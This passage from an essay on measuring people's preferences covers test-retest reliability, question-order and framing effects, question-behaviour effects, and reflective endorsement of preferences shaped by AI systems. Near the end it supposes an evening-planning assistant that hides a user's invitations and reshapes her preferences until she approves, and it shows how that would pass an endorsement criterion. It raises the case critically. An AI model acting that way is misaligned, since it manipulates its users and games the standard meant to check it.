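Asking twice within minutes measures noise because preferences have no time to change. Over eight weeks preferences can change, so two interviews that far apart can't show how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is real change. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate the two using three interviews.

Suppose volunteers rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they prefer the screen, at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks. The correlation is .60 between the first and second ratings, .60 between the second and third, and .48 between the first and third.

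If noise were the only reason for the disagreement, the time between interviews wouldn't matter and the last correlation would also be .60. If the ratings contained no noise, real changes would add up over the two intervals, and the last correlation would be .60 × .60, or .36. The actual figure lies between these, so the data contain some of each. Writing *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, Heise's method gives:

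Reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃ = .60 × .60 / .48 = .75

Stability over the first interval = *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃ = .48 / .60 = .80

Stability over the second interval = *r*₁₃ / *r*₁₂ = .48 / .60 = .80

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between people. Stability is the correlation between people's true preferences at the start and end of an interval. It depends on people's positions relative to one another, so if the assistant moved everyone ten points towards the screen, stability would be 1. Researchers need to compare the group averages to detect such a shift.

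The method assumes that the ratings are equally reliable every time and that errors in different interviews are unrelated. It also assumes that a person's preference at the third interview depends only on her preference at the second. A volunteer who falls out with her friends before the second interview and makes up with them before the third breaks this last assumption. Her preference really changed twice, but the method treats much of that change as noise.

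Memory causes the opposite problem. If some people recall their previous rating and repeat it, the correlations between neighbouring interviews might rise from .60 to .66. If the correlation between the first and third interviews stayed at .48, the estimated reliability would jump from .75 to .91 and the estimated stability would fall from .80 to .73, so even a small distortion can make noise look like real change.

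Even when the assumptions hold, the method doesn't show where the noise comes from. This is partly why Freeder and colleagues avoided models of this kind, which treat all noise as measurement error. A reliability of .75 could result from a vague question or from undecided volunteers.

### When researchers show people their old answers

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring figure. In 2023, participants in an earlier study wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them returned for a new experiment, and the researchers showed them what they had written. 488 of them (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used AI language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

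More than 8% might have answered differently if they had been asked the question again. Someone who answers again has to work out what she wants, while someone who sees her old statement only has to find it acceptable. The statement reminds her of what she thought and gives her a reason to be consistent. People sometimes even defend a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In many of the statements, participants also asked for things that few people would reject, such as honesty and politeness, so they might have agreed almost as readily with a stranger's statement.

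Kirk and colleagues then invited participants to edit the statement until it reflected their current views, and 46.8% made changes. Some edits only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions or dropped a rule, which suggests that "still represents my preferences" was a loose standard. When the researchers compared the topics in the old and updated statements, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. The comparison was bound to favour stability, because everyone started from their old text and anyone who left it alone counted as unchanged.

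The people who returned may also differ from those who didn't. Of the original study's 1,500 participants, 970 did not return. Depending on how they would have answered, the share of all participants who still agreed with their statement could be anywhere from 33% to 97%. The true share is probably not near the bottom of that range, since people leave survey platforms for many reasons unrelated to their views on AI.

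A second measure from the same experiment showed less consistency. Participants talked to four AI models at a time, then rated each conversation and ranked the four models. The ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of cases, even though people gave both in the same session and about the same conversations. This isn't a flip rate, because the questions took different forms and there were four options instead of two. But it shows how much people's answers about particular conversations can vary even when they think their general wishes for AI haven't changed.

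To test those general wishes properly, researchers could ask returning participants to write a new statement before showing them the old one. Judges who didn't know the dates could then compare the two. Researchers could also show some participants a stranger's statement and ask whether it represented their preferences. If 85% agreed with the stranger's, the 92% who agreed with their own would be very weak evidence that their wishes were stable.

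## Testing whether question order, framing or being asked moved the answer

Random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out when researchers add up a group's answers. Question order is a bigger threat to the total because it can shift many people's answers in the same direction, and interviewing more people doesn't remove that bias.

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. A random half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the share who said yes:

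| | When the question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in the first column and by 3 in the second. People who had just judged one man apparently judged the other more similarly.

Gallup split the sample at random, so any difference between the two halves' existing opinions of Clinton was due to chance. Clinton scored seven points higher in the half that heard the Gore question first. That gap estimates the order effect, which is how much the order of the questions changed the answers, give or take about six points.

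Some order effects are much larger. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) describes a 1950 study that asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters. When that question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about American reporters in communist countries, 73% did. In a 1982 repeat, the figures were 55% and 75%. A pollster would have found a 19-point rise over three decades by always asking the question first, but almost no change by always asking it second.

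Many survey designers randomize the order and report the average. For Clinton and Gore, this gives about 53% and 64%. The gap between them is smaller than the 18 points found when each was asked about first and larger than the 3 points found when each was asked about second. Randomizing spreads the bias across both politicians but doesn't remove it. The average would match people's real opinions only if the two orders were wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the data don't show that they were. Someone who wants to know what people say with no comparison in mind can use only the answers about whichever politician came first, which halves the sample for each question.

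Randomizing helps more when the aim is to compare groups. In the invented study of free evenings, researchers might ask a random half of each group how lonely they feel before asking whether they prefer friends or the screen, and ask the other half afterward. The loneliness question should shift both groups' totals about equally and leave the ten-point gap between them unchanged, unless the assistant changes how people react to that question. Researchers can check by calculating the gap separately for each order. But with 250 people in each of the four subgroups, the difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 12 points, so they would notice only a large problem.

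### The same share of mixed answers in both orders

Order effects don't all look like the Clinton and Gore case. Two ratings can also move further apart, rise together or fall together. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, nevertheless found a regularity across 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is about the same in both orders. For questions A and B:

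P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

This is the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. The Clinton and Gore poll fits it closely. These are the numbers of people who gave each pair of answers, leaving out anyone who didn't say yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 | 243 |
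| Yes to Clinton only | 20 | 11 |
| Yes to Gore only | 79 | 86 |
| No to both | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

Mixed answers came from 99 of 447 people (22.1%) in one order and 97 of 432 (22.5%) in the other. The share who said no to both fell from 29% to 21%, so the order did matter. A single poll of this size is a weak test, since it couldn't rule out a true difference of five points in mixed answers. The 70 surveys together are much stronger evidence. If the total share of mixed answers is the same in both orders, any increase in one kind of mixed answer must come with an equal decrease in the other. *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015) reports that the two changes correlated at −.82 across the surveys, where −1 would be a perfect match.

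A 1999 Gallup poll was a large exception to the pattern. It asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. Mixed answers made up 34% when Rose came first and 19% when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers described each player's offence just before asking about him, while the equality assumes that only the first question and its answer affect the second. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could treat each description as part of its question, in which case the equality should still hold. The news service Inside Science reports another exception, a survey with a third question between the two.

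### Whether the equality shows that judgement is quantum

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics that physicists use for measurements on particles, though they aren't suggesting that the brain is a quantum computer. Their model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The smaller the angle between the arrow and an answer's direction, the more likely she is to give that answer. Giving it turns the arrow to that direction, so she faces the next question in a different state of mind.

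In the simplest version, the chance that a person's second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore. The angle is the same in either order, so the same share of people give mixed answers, meaning yes to one and no to the other. In one example, the angle is 45 degrees and half of people give mixed answers in either order, even though 70% say yes to Clinton when his question comes first and 96% say yes to Gore when his does.

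But this simple version also implies equations that don't match the data. People who say yes to Clinton should then say yes to Gore exactly as often as people who say yes to Gore then say yes to Clinton. People who say no to the first question should say no to the second at that same rate, whichever question comes first. In the Gallup data, the four rates are 92%, 74%, 62% and 89%. Simple quantum models fail tests of this kind on most of the data sets researchers have tried. Versions with more dimensions still imply the equality without implying these extra equations, but they can also fit a wider range of results, so the surveys are a weaker test of them.

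A bigger problem for the quantum interpretation is that ordinary explanations can account for the equality too. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that the equality holds exactly if people sometimes repeat their first answer and otherwise answer the second question independently. Given the Gallup poll's ratings for questions asked first, people would have to repeat themselves about 54% of the time to produce the observed share of mixed answers.

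That account predicts the mixed answers correctly but not the ratings. Among the people in the table, it predicts a fall from 76% to 64% for Gore, close to the actual 67%, but a rise from 53% to 66% for Clinton, who reached only 59%. Wang and colleagues had already raised a similar objection. According to Kang, they found almost no correlation (.04) between the order effects in their surveys and those predicted by simple repetition. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a wider class of repetition-based models, which predict the equality and fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model.

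Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, suggest instead that people judge how likely a statement is by recalling examples, and that examples from the first question come to mind more easily during the second. This memory-based account also produces both order effects and the equality. But its current formula moves two related ratings in the same direction, whereas Clinton's rating rose and Gore's fell.

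In all these accounts, the first question directly influences the second answer. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, report that such influence is enough to explain every pair of questions in Wang and Busemeyer's data. It would fall short only if the shares of mixed answers in the two orders differed by more than the sum of the two order effects. For Clinton and Gore, the shares differ by 0.3 points and the order effects add up to about 15. Even for the baseball players, the figures are 15 and 25.

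Researchers also dispute what happens when people are asked question A, then B, then A again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argued in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that people usually repeat their answer to A, and that standard quantum models can't account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested the sequence on 325 people in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* and reported that answers to A became uncertain after B, as their theory predicts. This supports the theory only modestly, because people also change their answers for many other reasons, as flip rates show.

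Researchers can use the equality without taking a side. If the share of mixed answers differs clearly between orders, they should look for something else that changed, such as an explanation that interviewers read out between the questions. Matching shares don't show that the order had no effect or that either order is right. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026), a recent defence of the quantum approach, concludes that order effects are not "biases to be corrected away". That may be true for a simpler reason. If people construct some preferences when asked, as Slovic argues, they may have no answer that is independent of question order.

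Testing a questionnaire on an AI model first may not help a company much. Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but learned very little because the model's answers were almost completely fixed for 17 of 18 pairs of questions.

### What choices under two frames reveal

Question order is a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not which option they prefer. Another example is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show that researchers can learn something about preferences even when a frame has changed people's choices and each person has chosen only once.

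Suppose the company behind the evening-planning assistant randomly splits its users in half. For one half, the assistant plans a screen evening unless they object, and 70% end up with the screen. For the other half, it plans an evening with friends unless they object, and 40% end up with the screen.

We assume for now that nobody reacts against the default. The 40% of users who choose the screen when the default is friends would then also choose it when the screen is the default. The 30% who choose friends when the default is the screen would also choose friends when that is the default. The remaining 30% follow the default.

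70% of users choose consistently, and 57% of those (40 out of 70) prefer the screen. Averaging the two halves of the experiment gives 55% instead, which is closer to 50% because the average counts half of the followers (the other 30%) on each side, whatever they want.

Goldin and Reck note that voters who follow the wording of the question could decide a referendum that needs a large majority. Suppose 60% of voters ignore the wording and 70% of those are in favour, while the other 40% follow the wording. If officials randomly give half the voters one wording and half the opposite wording, the measure gets 62% of the vote. It misses a two-thirds threshold that it would have passed if only those who ignore the wording had voted.

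The followers' choices don't show what they want. The share of the company's users who prefer the screen could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the followers prefer it, to 70%, if all of them do. So the company can't say whether most of its users prefer the screen, even though most of the consistent ones do.

The bounds get much wider if some people react against the frame. A user who resents having an assistant plan her evening might reject whatever it suggests. She would choose friends when the default is the screen and the screen when the default is friends. The same 70% and 40% could then come from very different populations:

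| React against the default | Always choose the screen | Never choose it | Follow the default | Possible share of all users who prefer the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40–70% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30–80% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% | 10–100% |

The last row is the extreme case because nobody is left who never chooses the screen. Without a limit on how many people react against the default, the company can conclude only that between 10% and 100% of its users prefer the screen. But among the consistent users, at least 57% prefer the screen in every row, and the share rises as more people react against the default.

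Random error can have a similar effect. If people who ignore the default choose wrongly 13% of the time, about 11% of them would choose against it under both defaults by chance. An unreliable question could violate the assumption even if no user minds being steered.

Goldin and Reck's method also works only if the frame doesn't affect what people want. Their example is someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, when the season is a good reason to choose differently. Likewise, if the assistant has already invited the user's friends, watching a film would let them down, so the user's choice to go out may reflect a real preference.

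The method also assumes that people who choose the same option under either default prefer that option. An exhausted user might pick the screen both times and regret it both times. The method would still count her as preferring the screen, because it removes only the influence of the frame that researchers varied.

### Learning about the people who follow the frame

Goldin and Reck say that if people who follow a default have no preference worth respecting, the analysis can stop with the consistent group, whose choices don't depend on the default. Otherwise, researchers need to find out whether followers want the same things as the consistent group. One approach is to assume that followers want what consistent people of the same age, education and so on want. This works only if the researchers have recorded the characteristics that matter.

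The company could also make some people easier to sway, without changing what they want, by asking a random half of users to decide within five seconds. Suppose 80% of these users choose the screen when it is the default and 35% choose it when it isn't. Then 35% always choose it, 20% never do and 45% follow the default.

Under the time limit, the share of users who always choose the screen is 5 points lower than among users who had more time, and the share who never choose it is 10 points lower. So about one in three of the people whom the time limit turned into followers preferred the screen, compared with 57% of consistent users. If the same is true of the original followers, who are 30% of users, they add 10 points to the share who prefer the screen, bringing it to half of all users. This similarity is a guess, because people who follow a default even with plenty of time may differ from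 people who do so only in a hurry. The calculation still assumes that nobody reacts against the default.

Goldin and Reck applied their methods to employees whose company had changed whether it enrolled them in a pension plan by default. They concluded that most employees probably preferred to join, but found that preferences were strongly related to how easily the default swayed people. Employees who were likely to leave within two years, for example, were more likely to prefer staying out. So researchers can't assume that people who follow the default want what everyone else wants.

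Showing each person both frames to see who changes their choice can mislead, because people may remember their first choice and stick to it. Goldin and Reck also warn that the order of the frames can affect what people choose.

### Whether asking changes what people do

Everyone in these experiments faced a question or a choice, and only its presentation varied. To test whether asking itself has an effect, researchers also need a group of people they don't ask. Zwane and colleagues included such a group when they studied household surveys, and found that some of the surveys changed what people later did, which is called a question-behaviour effect.

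In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published the original demonstration that asking people to predict their behaviour can change it. He asked some people to predict whether they would do certain things and didn't ask others. According to *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), 31% of those who made a prediction later said they had done something socially desirable, compared with 4% of the rest. For undesirable behaviour, the figures were 40% of those who made a prediction and 68% of the rest.

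Later research suggests that the usual effect is far smaller. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests, and Wilding and colleagues combined 94. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 trials on health, all of which assigned people at random. The reviews measure the effect in standard deviations. The last column translates this into how many people would do something after a question if 50% would have done it anyway:

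| Evidence | Average effect | Share who act after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 | 61% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 | 56% |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| Miles and colleagues, six preregistered trials | −0.02 | 49% |

The reviews cover different behaviours, so better methods don't fully explain the decline down the table. But Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies, and Miles and colleagues found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. The preregistered trials are especially informative because the researchers committed to a plan in advance, which made it harder to report only the outcomes that showed an effect.

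These six results don't prove that asking never matters. One trial, on bowel cancer screening, supplied two thirds of the 59,053 participants, and the results differed a lot. The 22 health trials with the lowest risk of bias, whether preregistered or not, still showed an average effect of 0.07. A new study would probably find a small effect or none, with a real chance of a larger one for particular behaviours. Wood and colleagues found bigger effects for behaviours that were easy and socially desirable, and among students. A question about seeing friends might therefore change behaviour more than a question about attending a medical appointment.

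The kind of question may matter too. According to Wilding and colleagues, the earlier review found an average effect of 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their own behaviour and 0.12 when they asked only about intentions. These averages came from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher who wants to influence people's behaviour as little as possible should probably avoid asking them to predict it, for example by asking how many evenings they will spend with friends.

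Nobody has established why the effect occurs. A question might bring an existing attitude to mind, so that people act on it more often without wanting anything new, as Zwane and colleagues suspected. It might make people uncomfortable about not doing what they think they should. Or imagining an action might make it easier to carry out later. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations when they compared studies. They also note that some effects appeared up to 12 months after the questions, which is hard to explain if a question only brings an attitude to mind temporarily.

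### Four groups instead of two

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a trial design that can show whether answering a questionnaire before the treatment (a pre-test) changes the treatment's effect, which a normal trial can't. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups. One gets the pre-test and the treatment, one gets only the pre-test, one gets only the treatment, and one gets neither. All four groups answer the final questionnaire.

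Suppose the volunteers rate at the end, from 0 to 100, how strongly they prefer an evening with a screen, and that the group averages are:

| | With the assistant | Without the assistant | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pre-test | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Without a pre-test | 56 | 50 | 6 |

The pre-test doubled the effect of the assistant, from 6 points to 12, but had no effect on people without the assistant, who averaged 50 with or without the pre-test. A researcher who looked only at people without the assistant would have concluded that the pre-test was harmless. In the earlier notation, *a* is 6, *q* is 0 and *i* is 6, and a normal trial would have reported only *a* + *i*, or 12.

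The disadvantage is that it needs many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and there are 250 volunteers in each group, the margin of error for the assistant's average effect is about 2.5 points. For the extra effect of having both the assistant and the pre-test, it's about 5 points, so an estimate of 6 is only just distinguishable from zero. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be almost 8 points, and a researcher who found "no significant interaction" would have learned very little.

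In groups that skip the pre-test, researchers can't see which individuals changed or use people's starting points to make the estimate more precise, though random assignment still allows a fair comparison of averages. If tracking individuals matters most to them, they could put more people in the groups with a pre-test, but this makes the extra effect harder to detect.

Even a large study with four groups can't show whether the pre-test changed people's preferences or only their answers. If the extra effect also appears in records of how people spend their evenings, it is less likely that only their answers changed. The design also can't detect whether the final questionnaire influences the answers, because everyone takes it.

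A researcher could randomize the question order, the default and the pre-test in the same study. With the assistant as a fourth factor, this would split 1,000 volunteers into 16 groups of about 62. The researcher could still use all 1,000 people to estimate each factor's average effect, because half of them are on each side of every comparison. But the default might now change what people get used to during the eight weeks, so its effect on their final answers may no longer be just a framing effect.

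## Finding out what people endorse on reflection

A volunteer who has got used to quiet evenings may choose the screen whatever the default and whatever the order of the questions. She might still wish that she wanted something else. To find out which preferences people endorse, researchers have to get them to reflect and then record what they conclude. For the evening-planning assistant, they could ask any of these questions:

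| Procedure | Question |
|---|---|
| Second-order desires | Would you like to be someone who prefers evenings with a screen? |
| Regret | Looking back over last month, which evenings would you have spent differently? |
| Deliberation | Now that you have read about both kinds of evening and discussed them, which would you rather have? |
| Ideal preference | How much would you ideally want to watch a film tonight? |

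A woman could answer all four questions truthfully and seem to contradict herself. She might wish she were more sociable, regret none of her film nights, still be undecided after the discussion, and ideally want to watch a film tonight because she has a cold.

### Asking which wants a person wants to have

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) defined a second-order desire as a desire about another desire. His best-known example is a drug addict who hates his craving. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he has a further desire about which of these desires he should act on. Frankfurt called this further desire a second-order volition. He called someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton", who "does not care about his will" (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, *Frankfurt's Theory*).

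Researchers who use questionnaires can easily confuse second-order desires with second-order volitions. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Researchers should therefore ask a volunteer what she feels like doing, what she would like to feel like doing, and which of those desires she wants to act on. They should also let people answer that they don't mind, because a forced choice would make a wanton, who doesn't care which desire she acts on, look like someone with a firm view.

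This procedure assumes that the higher-order want reflects what the person endorses. But a woman who wishes she wanted to read more may have picked up that wish from a snobbish father, and she may or may not approve of having it. Researchers could ask the same question about each new want without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered this worry by appealing to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. Researchers could stop asking once a person is satisfied in this sense, but someone can also feel at ease because she has never considered an alternative.

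### Asking about regret

To measure regret, researchers record what people do, wait, then show them the record and ask what they would change. They should also ask what people would rather have done, since someone who regrets watching a film may have wanted an early night rather than company.

The procedure relies on people being better judges of an evening once they know how it went, which is only partly true. A volunteer may regret seeing her friends because she caught flu from one of them, although going was a sensible decision. She also can't regret missing a party if the assistant never showed her the invitation.

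People may feel little regret simply because they made the choice themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people, after choosing, came to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as many people's preferences about a free evening probably are. Researchers could check for this effect by letting a coin toss decide some evenings. If volunteers regret the evenings they chose much less than similar evenings decided by the coin toss, part of their satisfaction may come from having chosen.

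### Giving people information and time to discuss it

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 as a way to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. They then repeat the original survey questions. A comparison group that answers both surveys without the briefing or discussion shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

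Information can change what people say they want. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about their education depended partly on mistaken ideas about how learning works, and correcting those ideas changed the preferences. Deliberative polling also assumes that people change their minds for good reasons, but they may do so because the briefing favoured one side or because a confident person in their group did most of the talking.

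Discussion also makes people's answers less independent. If 500 volunteers talk in 50 groups of ten, and differences between the groups account for a tenth of the variation in final answers, the sample is worth about as much as 263 people who never met:

500 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 263

A researcher who ignores this will make the margin of error look about a quarter smaller than it is.

### Interviewing people about their values

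In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a shorter form of reflection with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account.

An AI interviewer built on GPT-4 then looked for the values behind participants' slogans and rules. It could ask what good thing a rule protects, when the participant had lived by the value, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It used the answers to write a "values card" listing what the participant attends to when making such a choice. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

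Next, participants read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about an invented person who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgements into a map of 85 values, with 100 links from less wise values to wiser ones. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought that their own value ended up in a fair place on the map. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. These results are encouraging for public acceptance of such a process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards describe what people value, because participants had edited the cards until they were satisfied, and people may recognise themselves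 in any sympathetic description.

Another result suggests that the cards may be rather general. Participants also chose which values it would be wise to apply to their request, from a mix of cards written for all three requests. They picked cards written for their own request 38.2% of the time and cards written for the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. But if a card about abortion advice suits a question about a boy who won't do his homework equally well, it may not give much guidance on either.

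The stories are a bigger problem, because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to have GPT-4 write a second story in which the person moves in the opposite direction, and to show each version to a random half of participants. If most people in both halves say the person became wiser, they are judging the storytelling rather than the change itself.

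Researchers can also learn from cases where people reject the description. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants saw an AI's assessment of their values next to their own questionnaire results. Where the two differed, the researchers asked whether the AI was wrong or had identified something the participants had missed about themselves.

### Recommending what people ideally want

A company can't interview every user about every article, but it can train an algorithm to predict what each user would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to build one model of actual preferences and one of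 ideal preferences.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each person rated 42 of the articles, and the models used these ratings to predict what that person would think of the other ten. The researchers then randomly gave people the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Both models beat the random pick on every measure. To compare the models with each other, the researchers used only the 2,504 people for whom the two would have picked different articles:

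| | Actual-preference pick | Ideal-preference pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and ten of the researchers' eleven preregistered predictions held. The one that failed was that people would say they would read more articles like the actual-preference pick. Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the ratings include those from people who would have avoided it.

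The experiment shows that an algorithm can give people something they consider more worthwhile but less fun. It gives weaker evidence on how many of them would accept that trade. Before people read their articles, the researchers offered them a random article from a set of ten as an alternative, and 60% of those with an ideal-preference pick said they would prefer the random one.

The comparison between the models was also uneven. Khambatta and colleagues tested them on participants in the training study, predicting each person's preferences with models trained on other people. On a 100-point scale, the ideal-preference model's pick scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference than the actual-preference model's pick, which scored only 4.4 points higher on actual preference. The ideal-preference model therefore gave up little of what people actually wanted. A large platform with years of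 clicks could probably predict actual preferences much better, so its users might lose more enjoyment if it switched to an ideal-preference model.

Using ideal preferences assumes that people's ideals are their own and that they have thought about them. Participants in the training study gave 52 ideal ratings one after another, with little chance to reflect. Some may have rated personal finance tips above a paternity scandal because they know which one a sensible person would read. They might have said afterwards that the finance tips had left them better off for the same reason. Khambatta and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone managed their money better or came back.

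### Prompting people to reflect while they scroll

People's ideals can change, and they may forget settings they chose months ago. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they use YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass may suggest a preference to avoid such clips. It also asks users whether particular videos match the preferences they have entered, and shows them summaries of what they have been watching. It then changes the feed by removing unwanted videos, inserting wanted ones, and simulating clicks and viewing in the background to influence YouTube's algorithm.

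Fifteen people took part for ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass. The other seven could enter the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, but had to remember to update them and to press a button when they wanted to adjust the feed again. These differences were statistically significant:

| | Compass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
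| Share of the feed that users had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

Compass users also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but neither difference was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how aware they were of what they watched, how much unwanted content they saw, how varied their feeds were, or how easy they found the system to use.

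The study provides strong evidence that people refine their preferences more often when the feed prompts them to. One participant in the comparison group forgot the system existed. The paper's abstract reports that Compass made people's viewing more purposeful, but the evidence for this comes from interviews, not ratings. With so few people, the ratings can't rule out a substantial benefit either. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts and assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random.

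The higher share of wanted videos doesn't show what reflection achieved, because Compass inserted 107 such videos itself and imitated clicks in the background far more often. A fairer test would give both groups the same automatic changes but show the prompts to only one. The preferences people entered were mostly topics, such as New York restaurants or the Champions League, so a user could get the videos she asked for and still regret staying up to watch them.

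Compass users became less likely to reject its suggestions over the sessions. Barua and colleagues take this to mean that the suggestions became more accurate. But users may also have got into the habit of agreeing, or come to want what the system kept suggesting. In the latter case, they would sincerely endorse the suggestions.

### When the system also changes the standard

A measure of endorsement may fail when a system influences people deeply enough. The argument goes like this:

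1. An influence on a person is acceptable if she endorses the result after reflection.
2. When she reflects, she relies on the values and beliefs she has at that time.
3. The influence can change those values and beliefs along with the preference she is judging.
4. She may therefore endorse the result only because the influence changed her.

If the second and third premises are true, the first can't be right as it stands, because it would make any sufficiently thorough influence acceptable.

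Kanwal and Tran propose a criterion that shows the difficulty clearly. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should limit how they do it. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, judges a person's whole history with a system by the preferences she has at the end:

Dissatisfaction(history, judged by final preferences) ≤ tolerance

A person's dissatisfaction is high if she would now prefer a different history that was readily available. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to calculate dissatisfaction. One simple way is to subtract her rating of what happened from her rating of the best alternative, and to count the result as zero if no alternative would have been better.

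Imagine that the company's assistant hides a volunteer's invitations so that she spends a month of evenings with a screen. At the start, she would rate such a month at 40 out of 100 and a month with friends at 80. The tolerance is 5:

| Effect on her preferences | Final rating of the screen month | Final rating of a month with friends | Dissatisfaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 40 | Fails |
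| Partial | 55 | 65 | 10 | Fails |
| Complete | 75 | 50 | 0 | Passes |

The assistant does the same thing in every row, and it passes only if it changes her completely. A company that trained its assistant to meet this criterion would reward it for changing people completely. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on the criterion alone, and some of their other limits are meant to prevent this kind of manipulation.

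Some philosophers would accept the result in the last row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a strict view on which people govern themselves as long as their motives fit their own higher-order attitudes, wherever those attitudes came from. On this view, an addict who doesn't object to his addiction is autonomous. But even if the volunteer now governs herself, it doesn't follow that the company was entitled to change her.

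The third premise is a factual claim, and it won't hold for every product. In the 2020 experiment on phone use, most people with the tool for setting daily limits chose to restrict their apps. Years of use had evidently not led them to approve of how much they used those apps. Systems that talk with people about how to live may have more influence on their standards. Regret also remains useful evidence, because if people object to a system's effect on them even after it has had every chance to change their standards, the company has a problem.

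### Judging from before and after

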